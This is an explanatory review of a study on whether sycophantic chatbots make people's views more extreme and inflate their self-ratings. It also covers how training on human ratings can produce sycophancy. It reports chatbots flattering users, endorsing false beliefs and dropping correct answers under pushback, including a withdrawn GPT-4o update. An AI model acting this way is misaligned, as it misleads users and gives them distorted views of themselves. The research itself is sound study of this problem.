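# Do Flattering Chatbots Make People Think Too Well of Themselves? The Study by Rathje and Colleagues and the Evidence Around It

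## What is a sycophantic chatbot, and what does it mean to be overconfident?

Short conversations with a chatbot that takes the user's side can leave people with more extreme political views, more certainty about those views, and a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, based on three experiments with 3,285 participants. Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased. The paper is a preprint, a paper made public before other researchers have reviewed it for a journal. It was still a preprint in January 2026, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

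Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or merits warrant. Confirming a correct sum is therefore not sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, count agreement as sycophantic only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. The word was first used for people who flatter others to get something from them. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a chatbot has no such motive, and trace its flattery to training data, training objectives and design choices.

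### Forms of sycophancy

A chatbot can go along with a user's mistaken belief. In a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked chatbots to analyze famous poems but attributed the poems to the wrong poets. One chatbot could identify John Donne as the author of "Song", but when the user attributed the poem to Sylvia Plath, the chatbot discussed it as hers.

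A sycophantic chatbot can also abandon a correct answer when the user questions it. In the same study, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologized and switched to India. An older model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

A third form of sycophancy is validating a user's decision. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the example of someone who left trash in a park that had no bins and got a chatbot's approval. A chatbot can also praise the user personally. For example, when a user shows it a design, it may compliment the user's intelligence however good or bad the design is.

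Sycophancy is sometimes detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to each question, but the two answers cannot both be correct.

Researchers do not fully agree on which behaviors count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which Rathje co-wrote, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors by whether the chatbot affirms the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or by subtler means such as leaving out the other side. It also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they differed widely on which behaviors qualified. The disagreement affects how models rank. Google's Gemini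 ranked as the most sycophantic model in a test built around giving way to factual objections, and as the least sycophantic in one built around social validation.

The experiments by Rathje and colleagues use a narrower definition. A sycophantic chatbot is one that the researchers instructed to validate and affirm the participant's view, whether or not there were good reasons for it. They instructed a disagreeable chatbot to question that view and present other perspectives.

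### How training on human ratings can produce it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, describe what usually follows, a procedure that engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.
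2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings and so can score new answers.
3. Engineers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

If people tend to rank an agreeable answer above an equally good one that corrects them, the reward model learns to score agreeable answers higher, and the third step trains the chatbot to give them, even if nobody intends this.

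Sharma and colleagues looked for that tendency in about 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how much each feature helped an answer win. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Some forms of sycophancy grew during the later stages of Claude 2's training, but sycophancy was already present when those stages began, so earlier training must have contributed.

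Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, later worked out the mathematics of the third step. In its idealized form, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward score and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30 of 100 answers, and every endorsing answer scores one point above every correcting answer. Endorsements rise to about 54 in 100 when β is 1 and about 76 when β is 2. If the correcting answers score one point higher instead, endorsements fall to about 14 when β is 1. A modest difference in scores can therefore cause a large change in behavior, in either direction.

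Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions and had the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The correcting answers scored higher on most of the others, even though the researchers had chosen the prompts to invite agreement. When the researchers then picked the top-scoring answer from more and more candidates, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. This supports the idea that selecting answers by reward increases sycophancy when the reward model scores agreement higher.

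Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 89% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some reason to be less sure. It examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. In a newer collection with raters from five countries, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was also often largest when the user was right.

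Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of sycophancy. Developers increasingly use AI models to rate responses, and some AI-written scoring guides for qualities such as "supportiveness" gave credit for validating the user's views. Training a small model on these guides raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with training on guides with the opposite emphasis. The other source was a short profile of the user placed just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models. Human ratings therefore seem to be only one of the causes of sycophancy, and their effect is uneven.

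The best-known case of sycophancy in a public product was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, released it.

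### Extremity and certainty

Attitude extremity is how far a person's position is from the midpoint of the scale, in either direction. Attitude certainty is how sure the person says they are of that position. Hedrih reports that participants in the first experiment rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty separately, before and after the conversation.

Ana, an invented person, rates her support for gun control at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her extremity is 20, the distance between her rating and the midpoint of 50. She rates her certainty at 60. A conversation could change these numbers in several ways.

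| | Position | Extremity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana becomes surer of the same view | 70 | 20 | 85 |
| Ana moves outward, no surer than before | 85 | 35 | 60 |
| Ana changes sides | 30 | 20 | 60 |

The measure does not capture the change in the last row, where Ana reverses her opinion but her extremity stays the same, so a full account of attitude change also needs the direction. Averaging raw positions, on the other hand, can hide changes in extremity. If Ana goes from 70 to 85 while her neighbor Ben goes from 30 to 15, their average stays at 50 even though both have become more extreme.

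None of these numbers measures whether Ana is right, because people can have excellent reasons for an extreme view and can be very sure of something true.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence is more confidence than a person's accuracy or ability justifies, so detecting it requires measuring both the confidence and the accuracy or ability. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that psychologists had been using the word for three different errors. Suppose Ana takes a ten-question quiz.

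- Overestimation is overrating one's own performance. Ana thinks she got eight answers right and she got five.
- Overplacement is overrating oneself against others. She thinks she beat 80% of the people who took the quiz and she beat half of them.
- Overprecision is being too sure of one's answers. Asked for ten quantities, such as the length of the Nile, she gives a range for each and says she is 90% sure that the true figure lies inside it. About nine of the ten ranges should then contain the truth, and only five do.

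The errors need not go together. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did better. *Overconfidence*, an online chapter, explains this partly by people's imperfect information about how they performed. Someone who scores nine on an easy quiz may cautiously guess eight for herself and seven for everyone else, because she knows even less about how they did. She has underestimated her own score and, if the others also got nine, overestimated her rank, without necessarily being vain.

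Evidence for one kind of overconfidence therefore doesn't establish another, and a rise in certainty doesn't establish any of them without a measure of accuracy. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, a study of medical judgments, computes overconfidence as average confidence minus average accuracy, which works because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. Whether gun control is a good policy has no agreed correct answer to score against. If Ana's certainty about it rises from 60 to 85, she has become more confident, but the rise alone doesn't show that she has become overconfident.

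The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits. *Overconfident about overconfidence* repeats the much-quoted figure that 93% of American drivers rate themselves as better than average. Some papers, including *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*, use the term interchangeably with overplacement, but it helps to distinguish them because the effect is a pattern in a group, while overplacement is an error by a particular person.

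The pattern does not show that any given driver is wrong, for three reasons. First, most drivers can be better than the average. If nine drivers out of ten have never had an accident and the tenth has had ten, the average is one accident each, and nine of the ten are better than that. Second, if "average" means the driver in the middle of the ranking, no more than half can be above it, so at least 43 of every 100 drivers must be mistaken. But we can't identify them from the survey, and a good driver who claims to be better than average is correct. Third, people may apply different standards. A cautious driver and a quick one can each be the better driver by their own standard, and standards for traits such as empathy can vary even more.

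### What random assignment allows one to conclude

According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, Rathje and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start in politics, personality and every other trait, measured or not. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. A survey couldn't establish this, because people who are already sure of themselves may seek out agreeable chatbots, and certainty and flattery would then appear together even if flattery had no effect.

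The conclusion applies to the group average, so some participants may not have changed. It also applies to the combined effect of everything that differed between the conversations. A chatbot told to affirm a view may praise the user and supply one-sided facts in the same reply, and researchers cannot tell from random assignment alone which of the two caused the effect. Rathje and colleagues separated them in their third experiment by having some chatbots give facts and others only validate or disagree.

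## What did the experiments do, and did people's views become more extreme?

Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye, Laura Globig, Raunak Pillai, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Jay Van Bavel posted their preprint on September 28, 2025. PsyPost covered it in an article by Hedrih on January 19, 2026, and Futurism followed on February 1 with *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* (Landymore, 2026). The headline refers to the Dunning-Kruger effect, a supposed tendency of the least competent people to be the most confident. No revised or peer-reviewed version of the preprint seems to have appeared, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) still cited the 2025 version in November 2026.

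People's views became more extreme after they talked with a sycophantic chatbot, though the average change was small in the one experiment with published figures. Part of the difference between the chatbots' effects came from the disagreeable chatbot, which made views more moderate.

### The three experiments

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. According to Hedrih and Tech Policy Press, experiment 1 worked like this:

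1. Participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.
2. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups.
3. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o.
4. Participants rated their agreement and certainty again.

One group discussed gun control with a sycophantic chatbot instructed to affirm the participant's view. A second group discussed it with a disagreeable chatbot instructed to question that view, and a third with the default chatbot, which had no instructions from the researchers. The control group talked with a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

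The instructions did not favor either side of the gun debate, so a sycophantic chatbot should argue for gun control with supporters and against it with opponents. Hedrih notes that the researchers also kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even. If a chatbot argued for gun control with everybody, supporters would become more extreme and opponents less so, and in a balanced sample the two changes would tend to cancel out. A rise in average extremity is therefore hard to explain by a chatbot that pushed everyone in the same political direction.

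Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with three other topics and a newer model, GPT-5. This tested whether the first results were specific to gun control or GPT-4o. Experiment 3 used GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It dropped the default chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that did not.

| | Participants | Topics | Models | Groups |
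|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Sycophantic, disagreeable, default, control |
| Experiment 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | Sycophantic, disagreeable, default, control |
| Experiment 3 | 1,183 | At least one of the four topics above | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Sycophantic with facts, sycophantic without facts, disagreeable with facts, disagreeable without facts, control |

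The sample sizes, models and groups in the table come from Hedrih, who does not name the topic of experiment 3. The abstract of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* mentions four topics, and experiments 1 and 2 cover all four, so experiment 3 must have reused at least one of them. Landymore describes four groups in every experiment, but only the first two experiments had four. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 271 people in experiment 1, 255 in experiment 2 and 237 in experiment 3.

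### How far views moved

Tech Policy Press reports that in experiment 1, attitude extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and attitude certainty by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot, while extremity fell by 2.28 points with the disagreeable one. The default chatbot did not significantly raise extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would.

The fall of 2.28 points is a difference from the control group. The quoted passage about the rise of 2.68 points does not name a comparison, but the control group is the most likely one. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

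effect = (after − before, sycophantic group) − (after − before, control group)

Subtracting the control group's change matters because ratings drift even when nobody tries to influence them. A participant who first answers 98 out of 100 may answer 94 a few minutes later just because people don't reproduce their answers exactly, and there is more room below 98 than above it. If average extremity rose by 2 points in the sycophantic group and fell by 0.68 points in the control group, the effect would be 2.68 points.

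Ana, the invented supporter of gun control from the previous section, started with a position of 70, an extremity of 20 and a certainty of 60. If each chatbot had the average effect on her, the sycophantic one would move her position to about 73 and her certainty to about 64, while the disagreeable one would move her position to about 68. She would remain a moderate supporter either way, and her friends would probably not notice a difference. The move from 70 to 73 is less than a fifth of the way to 85, the more extreme position in the earlier example.

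Neither Tech Policy Press nor Hedrih describes the scale, so the shift may be even smaller. On a scale from 0 to 100, nobody can be more than 50 points from the middle. If the researchers expressed extremity as a percentage of those 50 points, 2.68 percentage points would be 1.34 points on Ana's scale, and she would move from 70 to about 71.

The figures also don't show that certainty changed more than extremity. Certainty rose by 4.04 points, about 4% of its 100-point range. Extremity rose by 2.68 points, which is about 5% of its range if that range is only 50 points.

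The average also doesn't show how the change was spread across people. Everyone could have moved toward the extremes by about 2.7 points, or one person in ten could have moved by about 27 points while the rest didn't move. The second would be more worrying, since a few people would have changed their views considerably after a few minutes of chat. Distinguishing the two would require the distribution of individual changes.

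Neither Tech Policy Press nor Hedrih gives margins of error, but their figures allow rough limits. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. (If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.) The interval normally extends equally far above and below the estimate, so if the rise of 2.68 points was significant, its interval lies between 0 and 5.36. By the same reasoning, the interval lies between 0 and 4.56 points for the fall in extremity and between 0 and 8.08 for the rise in certainty.

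The actual intervals could be much narrower, depending on how much individual changes varied. Suppose the changes in extremity had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 12 points. With 271 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 1.96 × 12 × √(2/271), or 2 points. The effect of the sycophantic chatbot would then plausibly be between 0.7 and 4.7 points. Even under this fairly favorable assumption, the largest plausible effect is almost seven times the smallest, although the direction of the effect is clearer.

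The public summaries of experiments 2 and 3 give the direction of the effects but not their size. Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract, without separating the experiments, that sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and that disagreeable ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) describe the same results more cautiously in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment on how AI advice affects economic choices. They write that explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models "sometimes shift reported attitudes". "Sometimes" suggests that the effects did not appear in every comparison, and they were absent from at least one comparison in experiment 3.

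### One-sided facts or validation?

A sycophantic chatbot could make Ana's view more extreme through the facts it supplies or through its praise. To find out which matters, the researchers built four chatbots for experiment 3. The table gives invented examples of how each might respond to Ana.

| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Describes studies that link stricter gun laws to fewer deaths | Calls her view thoughtful and her worries understandable |
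| Disagreeable | Describes studies that found no such link | Suggests that she may be overlooking how gun owners see the issue |

If validation alone makes people more extreme, the two chatbots in the right-hand column should produce different results. If the facts matter, the difference should be larger in the left-hand column.

Tech Policy Press reports that participants ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than with the disagreeable one when both gave facts. This difference did not appear when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation.

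If this is right, the part of sycophancy that people enjoy is different from the part that changes their views. Telling Ana that her view is thoughtful would please her without making it much more extreme. A chatbot could make her view more extreme by choosing facts that support it, even while sounding neutral.

The conclusion depends partly on a difference that was not statistically significant, which can happen because the difference is small or because the measurement is imprecise. Suppose the gap between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots was 5 points with facts and 2 points without them, each with a margin of error of 3 points. The first gap would be significant and the second would not. But the difference between the gaps would be 3 points with a margin of about 4.2, so the experiment would not have shown that facts changed the gap. The right test compares the two gaps directly,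 but Tech Policy Press reports each gap separately and does not mention such a test.

Validation alone probably had a small effect on extremity or none. With about 237 people in each group and the same assumed spread as before, the margin of error for a gap between groups would be about 2.2 points. A gap as large as the one between the sycophantic and disagreeable groups in experiment 1, about 5 points, would probably have shown up between the chatbots without facts, but a gap of 1 or 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

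Removing the facts may also have made the chatbot's replies shorter, vaguer and less relevant to the topic. Participants might then have changed their views less because the conversation gave them less to think about, rather than because it lacked facts. Testing a chatbot that argued from principle, for example by appealing to individual liberty or the right to safety, without citing facts would help to separate these explanations.

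Experiment 3 also lacked a chatbot that gave facts from both sides. The researchers compared facts for the participant's view with facts against it, so the result shows that it matters which side the facts favor. They would have needed to compare facts for the participant's view with a balanced set to show how much one-sidedness contributes. The default chatbot might have provided that comparison, if it tends to present both sides, but the experiment did not include it.

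### Which chatbot produced the difference?

If the disagreeable chatbot made people more moderate, their views would be more extreme after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the disagreeable one, even if the sycophantic chatbot had no effect. Only a comparison with the control group can show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme.

In experiment 1, both chatbots contributed to the gap between their groups. If both effects were measured against the control group, the gap is 2.68 + 2.28 = 4.96 points, with 54% from the sycophantic chatbot and 46% from the disagreeable one. Given the margins of error, these shares are too close to tell which chatbot had the larger effect.

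The published comparison from experiment 3 can't be used for this calculation because it compares the sycophantic chatbot with facts to the disagreeable chatbot with facts. A 5-point gap between them, for example, could come from a 5-point rise with the first, a 5-point fall with the second, or some of both. Experiment 3 had a control group, so its data should show how much each chatbot contributed. Until those figures are public, the finding about facts supports the claim that the two kinds of facts have different effects more strongly than the claim that flattering facts make people more extreme.

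The way the researchers measured extremity may also make the effect of a sycophantic chatbot look smaller than it is. Someone who starts at 98 can move outward by only 2 points but can move a long way inward, and on polarizing topics many people probably start near one end of the scale. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for such a ceiling effect in their experiment and found no evidence that it explained their results. But their tasks included investment decisions and sharing money, where people may be less likely to start at an extreme.

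The scale can also hide some of the effect of a disagreeable chatbot. If the chatbot persuades a participant to move from 55 to 40, her extremity score rises from 5 to 10, so she is recorded as more extreme even though she now agrees with the chatbot.

Other experiments suggest that disagreement affects people at least as much as agreement does. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed participants shifted their opinions more than either of two other types, one of which reinforced their views. This is partly expected, because a chatbot that reinforces an opinion gives people little reason to change it.

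Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. They randomly gave each person one of four versions of the same model. One version had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had instructions to judge the user's claims on their merits and disagree when appropriate. People who talked with this last version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked with the first. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions.

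That result is weak evidence against the findings on extremity. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people in each of their four groups, compared with about 271 in experiment 1, so a shift of 2 or 3 points would have been hard to detect even with three topics per person. They also counted how often opinions changed, which is different from measuring the average distance from the midpoint. Their result on confidence does agree with Rathje and colleagues' claim that challenging people makes them less certain.

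Landymore writes in Futurism that the disagreeable chatbot "wasn't able to really move the needle" on political beliefs, but Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that disagreeable chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain. Hedrih, whose article Landymore was drawing on, reports the same reductions.

In experiment 1, extremity fell by 2.28 points with the disagreeable chatbot, which supports the abstract. Landymore may have meant that this change was too small to matter, but the rise with the sycophantic chatbot was only 0.4 points larger, so dismissing one for its size would mean dismissing both. He may also have been referring to a particular comparison in experiment 2 or 3, which would fit the "sometimes" in Conlon and Schwardmann's summary. The best reading is that disagreeable chatbots did make views more moderate in experiment 1, but it is unclear whether they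 did so to the same degree in every experiment. The evidence that certainty fell is the abstract's general statement, since neither Hedrih nor Tech Policy Press gives a figure.

### How well does the design hold up?

The control group talked about pets, so its conversation differed from the sycophantic one in topic as well as in flattery. Perhaps thinking about gun control for a few minutes makes people's views more extreme, whatever the chatbot tells them. If so, an effect of the topic would look like an effect of flattery.

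The other groups in experiment 1 provide the best answer to this objection. People who discussed gun control with the disagreeable chatbot became more moderate in their views, and those who discussed it with the default chatbot did not become significantly more extreme. Thinking about the topic therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people's views more extreme. This answer is incomplete, though, because the default chatbot could have had a small effect that the experiment missed.

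Using a conversation about pets as the control, rather than no conversation, accounts for the novelty of the task and the pleasantness of chatting with a machine. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the opposing party, also used a control chatbot that debated cats and dogs. The two chatbots had the same interface, underlying model and norms of politeness, and differed only in topic. Conlon and Schwardmann used a control group without a chat, which shows how people would have decided without AI, the more practical question.

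Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. They stated a view, discussed it and then stated it again, so they could easily have worked out that the study was about changing minds. Some may have adjusted their second answer to be helpful. The chatbots' behavior was another clue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could correctly tell whether a chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, although they were less likely to notice disagreement from a chatbot on their own political side. The experimenters suggest that its respectful tone may have softened the disagreement.

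Experiment 3 provides some evidence against this explanation. A participant whose chatbot only praises her view can guess the study's purpose about as easily as one whose chatbot also supplies facts. If people had been changing their answers to please the researchers, the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots without facts should have produced different results, but Tech Policy Press reports no difference in extremity between them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a chatbot full of facts may look more like an attempt at persuasion and so give participants a stronger hint.

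Another weakness is that the results on extremity and certainty rely on self-reports. Someone can move a slider from 60 to 64 without feeling any surer, and two people may mean different things by 60. Asking people how confident they are can also change their other ratings. In two of the three experiments in *Rating our certainty*, it made ratings of likeability or agreement more extreme. In the other experiment, it made estimates of people's ages slightly less extreme. One proposed explanation is that stating their confidence commits people to their initial reaction.

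Rathje and colleagues asked about certainty before and after the conversation, and these questions may themselves have made participants' views more extreme. But every group answered them, so if they made everyone's views one point more extreme, that point would disappear when the researchers subtracted the change in the control group. The questions would distort the comparison only if they had a stronger effect on people who had just talked with a sycophantic chatbot. That could happen, for instance, if people find it easier to commit to a view when they have fresh arguments in mind.

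Self-reports can also predict behavior. Before each decision in their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning, with no reward for an accurate answer. Among people who had no chat, the stated leaning significantly predicted the actual choice in 29 of 30 tasks. The other task had a wording error that seems to have reversed people's answers. These results make it harder to dismiss stated attitudes as unrelated to behavior, but they don't show that a shift of 2.68 points on a scale would change how anyone votes, donates or argues.

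Finally, participants gave their second ratings right after the conversation, when the chatbot's arguments were still fresh. With this timing, fewer people drop out and they have had no time to read the news or talk with friends, so the researchers can be more confident that the conversation caused the change. But the ratings cannot show whether the change lasted until the next day. This limits the support for Rathje and colleagues' warning, in the abstract, that people's preference for sycophantic AI may create "echo chambers". For that to happen, the small changes would have to last or build up over many conversations, and a rating taken minutes after a single chat cannot show either.

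## Did flattery make people think they were better than others?

According to the abstract of Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, sycophantic chatbots strengthened people's belief that they are "better than average" on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Landymore's Futurism article lists six traits: intelligent, moral, empathic, informed, kind and insightful. He adds that people rated themselves lower after talking with the disagreeable chatbot.

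Flattery therefore probably raised people's opinion of themselves, at least for a few minutes. It is harder to tell whether it made them overconfident. The result is not evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect, despite Futurism's headline.

The abstract does not give the size of the change, and neither does Hedrih, who repeats the abstract's statement. Tech Policy Press gives figures for extremity and certainty but leaves out the self-ratings. Neither Hedrih nor Tech Policy Press gives the wording of the question or identifies which of the three experiments included it.

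What can be concluded from the answers depends on how the question was worded. If it was "What percentage of people are you more intelligent than?", the true answers for a whole population average 50, so an average answer of 65 means people overrate themselves as a group. If participants instead placed themselves on a scale from "much worse than average" to "much better than average", most of them could be right, just as most drivers can have fewer accidents than average if a few drivers have many.

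As with extremity, the meaning of this result depends on the comparison group. The abstract's word "inflated" suggests that self-ratings rose relative to the control group, but a comparison with the disagreeable group would also include any fall in that group's self-ratings.

### Is a higher self-rating overconfidence?

Suppose Ana, the invented gun control supporter, thinks she is more empathic than 60% of people, and a flattering conversation raises this to 65%. Her error has grown from 10 points to 15 if she is really more empathic than 50% of people, but has shrunk from 15 points to 10 if she is really more empathic than 75%. We can't tell which happened from her rating alone, and neither the abstract nor the press coverage mentions a test of intelligence or empathy.

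Rathje and colleagues could reply that random assignment makes such a test unnecessary. For any group,

average error = average self-rating − average true standing

The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so the groups should have about the same true standing on average, and greater ability can't explain a gap between their self-ratings. If the sycophantic group rates itself 68 on average and the control group rates itself 65, the sycophantic group's average error is 3 points higher, whatever the true standing is.

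This reply is mostly right. Flattery raised self-ratings for reasons unrelated to how intelligent or kind people were, but the ratings may not have ended up too high. If the control group underrated itself by 5 points, for example, the sycophantic group underrated itself by only 2, so flattery made people's self-ratings more accurate.

People probably don't usually underrate themselves on traits like these. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites research in which people rated themselves above the average person, especially on traits they considered important, which for most people would include intelligence and kindness. If participants already rated themselves too highly, flattery increased their average error.

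However, people sometimes underrate themselves on tests. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on how people learn with AI assistants, 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test worth six points. On average, participants without AI scored 0.93 points more than they had predicted, and those with an ordinary AI assistant scored 0.53 points more. The three other groups also underestimated their scores, and the differences between the five groups were not significant. A flattering chatbot that raised everyone's prediction by half a point would have made the average prediction in every group more accurate.

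The reply also assumes that the conversation didn't change the traits themselves. A few minutes of conversation won't make anyone more intelligent, but it can make them better informed. People who have just heard several facts about gun control know more about it than they did before, unlike people who talked about cats and dogs, so a slightly higher rating on "informed" might be fair. This probably isn't the main explanation, because a disagreeable chatbot can also teach people something about gun control, and Landymore reports that self-ratings fell after people talked to one.

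Even if flattery made the average error worse, it may have helped some people. Du and colleagues suggest that praise from a chatbot can improve people's view of themselves and their belief in their abilities in the short term, but that repeated and excessive praise can lead to overconfidence. Their paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, but the distinction is reasonable. Five extra points would be good for Ana if she habitually underrated herself, though a single conversation can't show how a year of compliments would affect her.

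"Overconfidence" is therefore a defensible word for the average result if people started out rating themselves too highly. The more exact term would be "overplacement", which means overrating oneself relative to others.

### A better mood or a higher opinion of oneself?

A pleasant conversation can also put people in a good mood, which may lead them to rate themselves higher on almost any question. In that case, the ratings would rise and then fall back within the hour, with no lasting change in what people thought of themselves.

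Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants and concluded that sycophantic AI immediately provides emotional support and esteem support, the kind that makes people feel valued. In one of the studies, 391 American adults talked with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and then rated the support it had given them. But these were ratings of the chatbot, and Ana could find a chatbot very supportive without concluding that she is more intelligent than she had thought.

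The list of traits is also consistent with a change in mood. A conversation about gun control gives Ana little evidence about how kind she is, so if she rates herself as kinder as well as more intelligent and insightful, a general good feeling is a more natural explanation than something she concluded from the discussion. But the chatbot may have told her that her concern for victims showed compassion, which would give her a specific reason to think she is kind.

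Experiment 3 separated validation from facts, so it could help test the mood explanation if it included the self-ratings. If validation alone raised them, they would have moved together with enjoyment, as we would expect if mood were the cause. Mood would be a less likely cause if they rose only when the chatbot supplied facts. The abstract contains no such conclusion about the self-ratings.

Researchers could start by measuring mood after the conversation, but people who feel good about themselves also tend to be in a good mood, so a correlation between mood and self-ratings wouldn't show which caused which. A better test would add a group that watches a funny video and receives no praise. If that group's self-ratings rose as much as the sycophantic group's, a good mood would be enough to explain the result. Researchers could also ask about traits unrelated to the conversation, such as punctuality,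 since a good mood should raise those ratings too. Asking everyone again the next day would show whether the change outlasted the mood.

Another possibility is that people came to think less of others. A chatbot that takes Ana's side on gun control may make people who disagree with her seem ignorant or callous. If she then lowers her estimate of the average person, she will consider herself more moral than average even if her opinion of herself hasn't risen. To check this, researchers would have to ask people to rate themselves and the average person separately.

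### Are chatbots "Dunning-Kruger machines"?

The Dunning-Kruger effect in Futurism's headline is the tendency of people who are worst at a task to overrate their performance the most. As Koch (2026) explains in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Justin Kruger and David Dunning found it in tests of logical reasoning, grammar and humor. The best performers slightly underrated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognizing good work takes the same skills as doing it, so a person who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't see their own mistakes.

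Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern needs this explanation. Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses that they did better than 65% of the others. On average, people in the bottom quarter did better than 12.5%, so they overrate themselves by 52.5 points, while people in the top quarter did better than 87.5%, so they underrate themselves by 22.5 points. A graph would show a dramatic Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the low scorers had no less insight than the high scorers.

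Luck adds to the same problem. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they guessed badly that day, and if they judge themselves by their usual ability, they will seem to overrate themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that some researchers consider the effect a statistical artifact, but cite large studies that found it again in verbal and logical reasoning.

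Whichever side is right, a rise in average self-ratings doesn't establish the effect. If flattery adds 3 points to everyone's guess in the example, the bottom quarter overrates itself by 55.5 points and the top quarter underrates itself by 19.5. The difference between the two groups' errors is 75 points both before and after, so the relationship between skill and error is the same.

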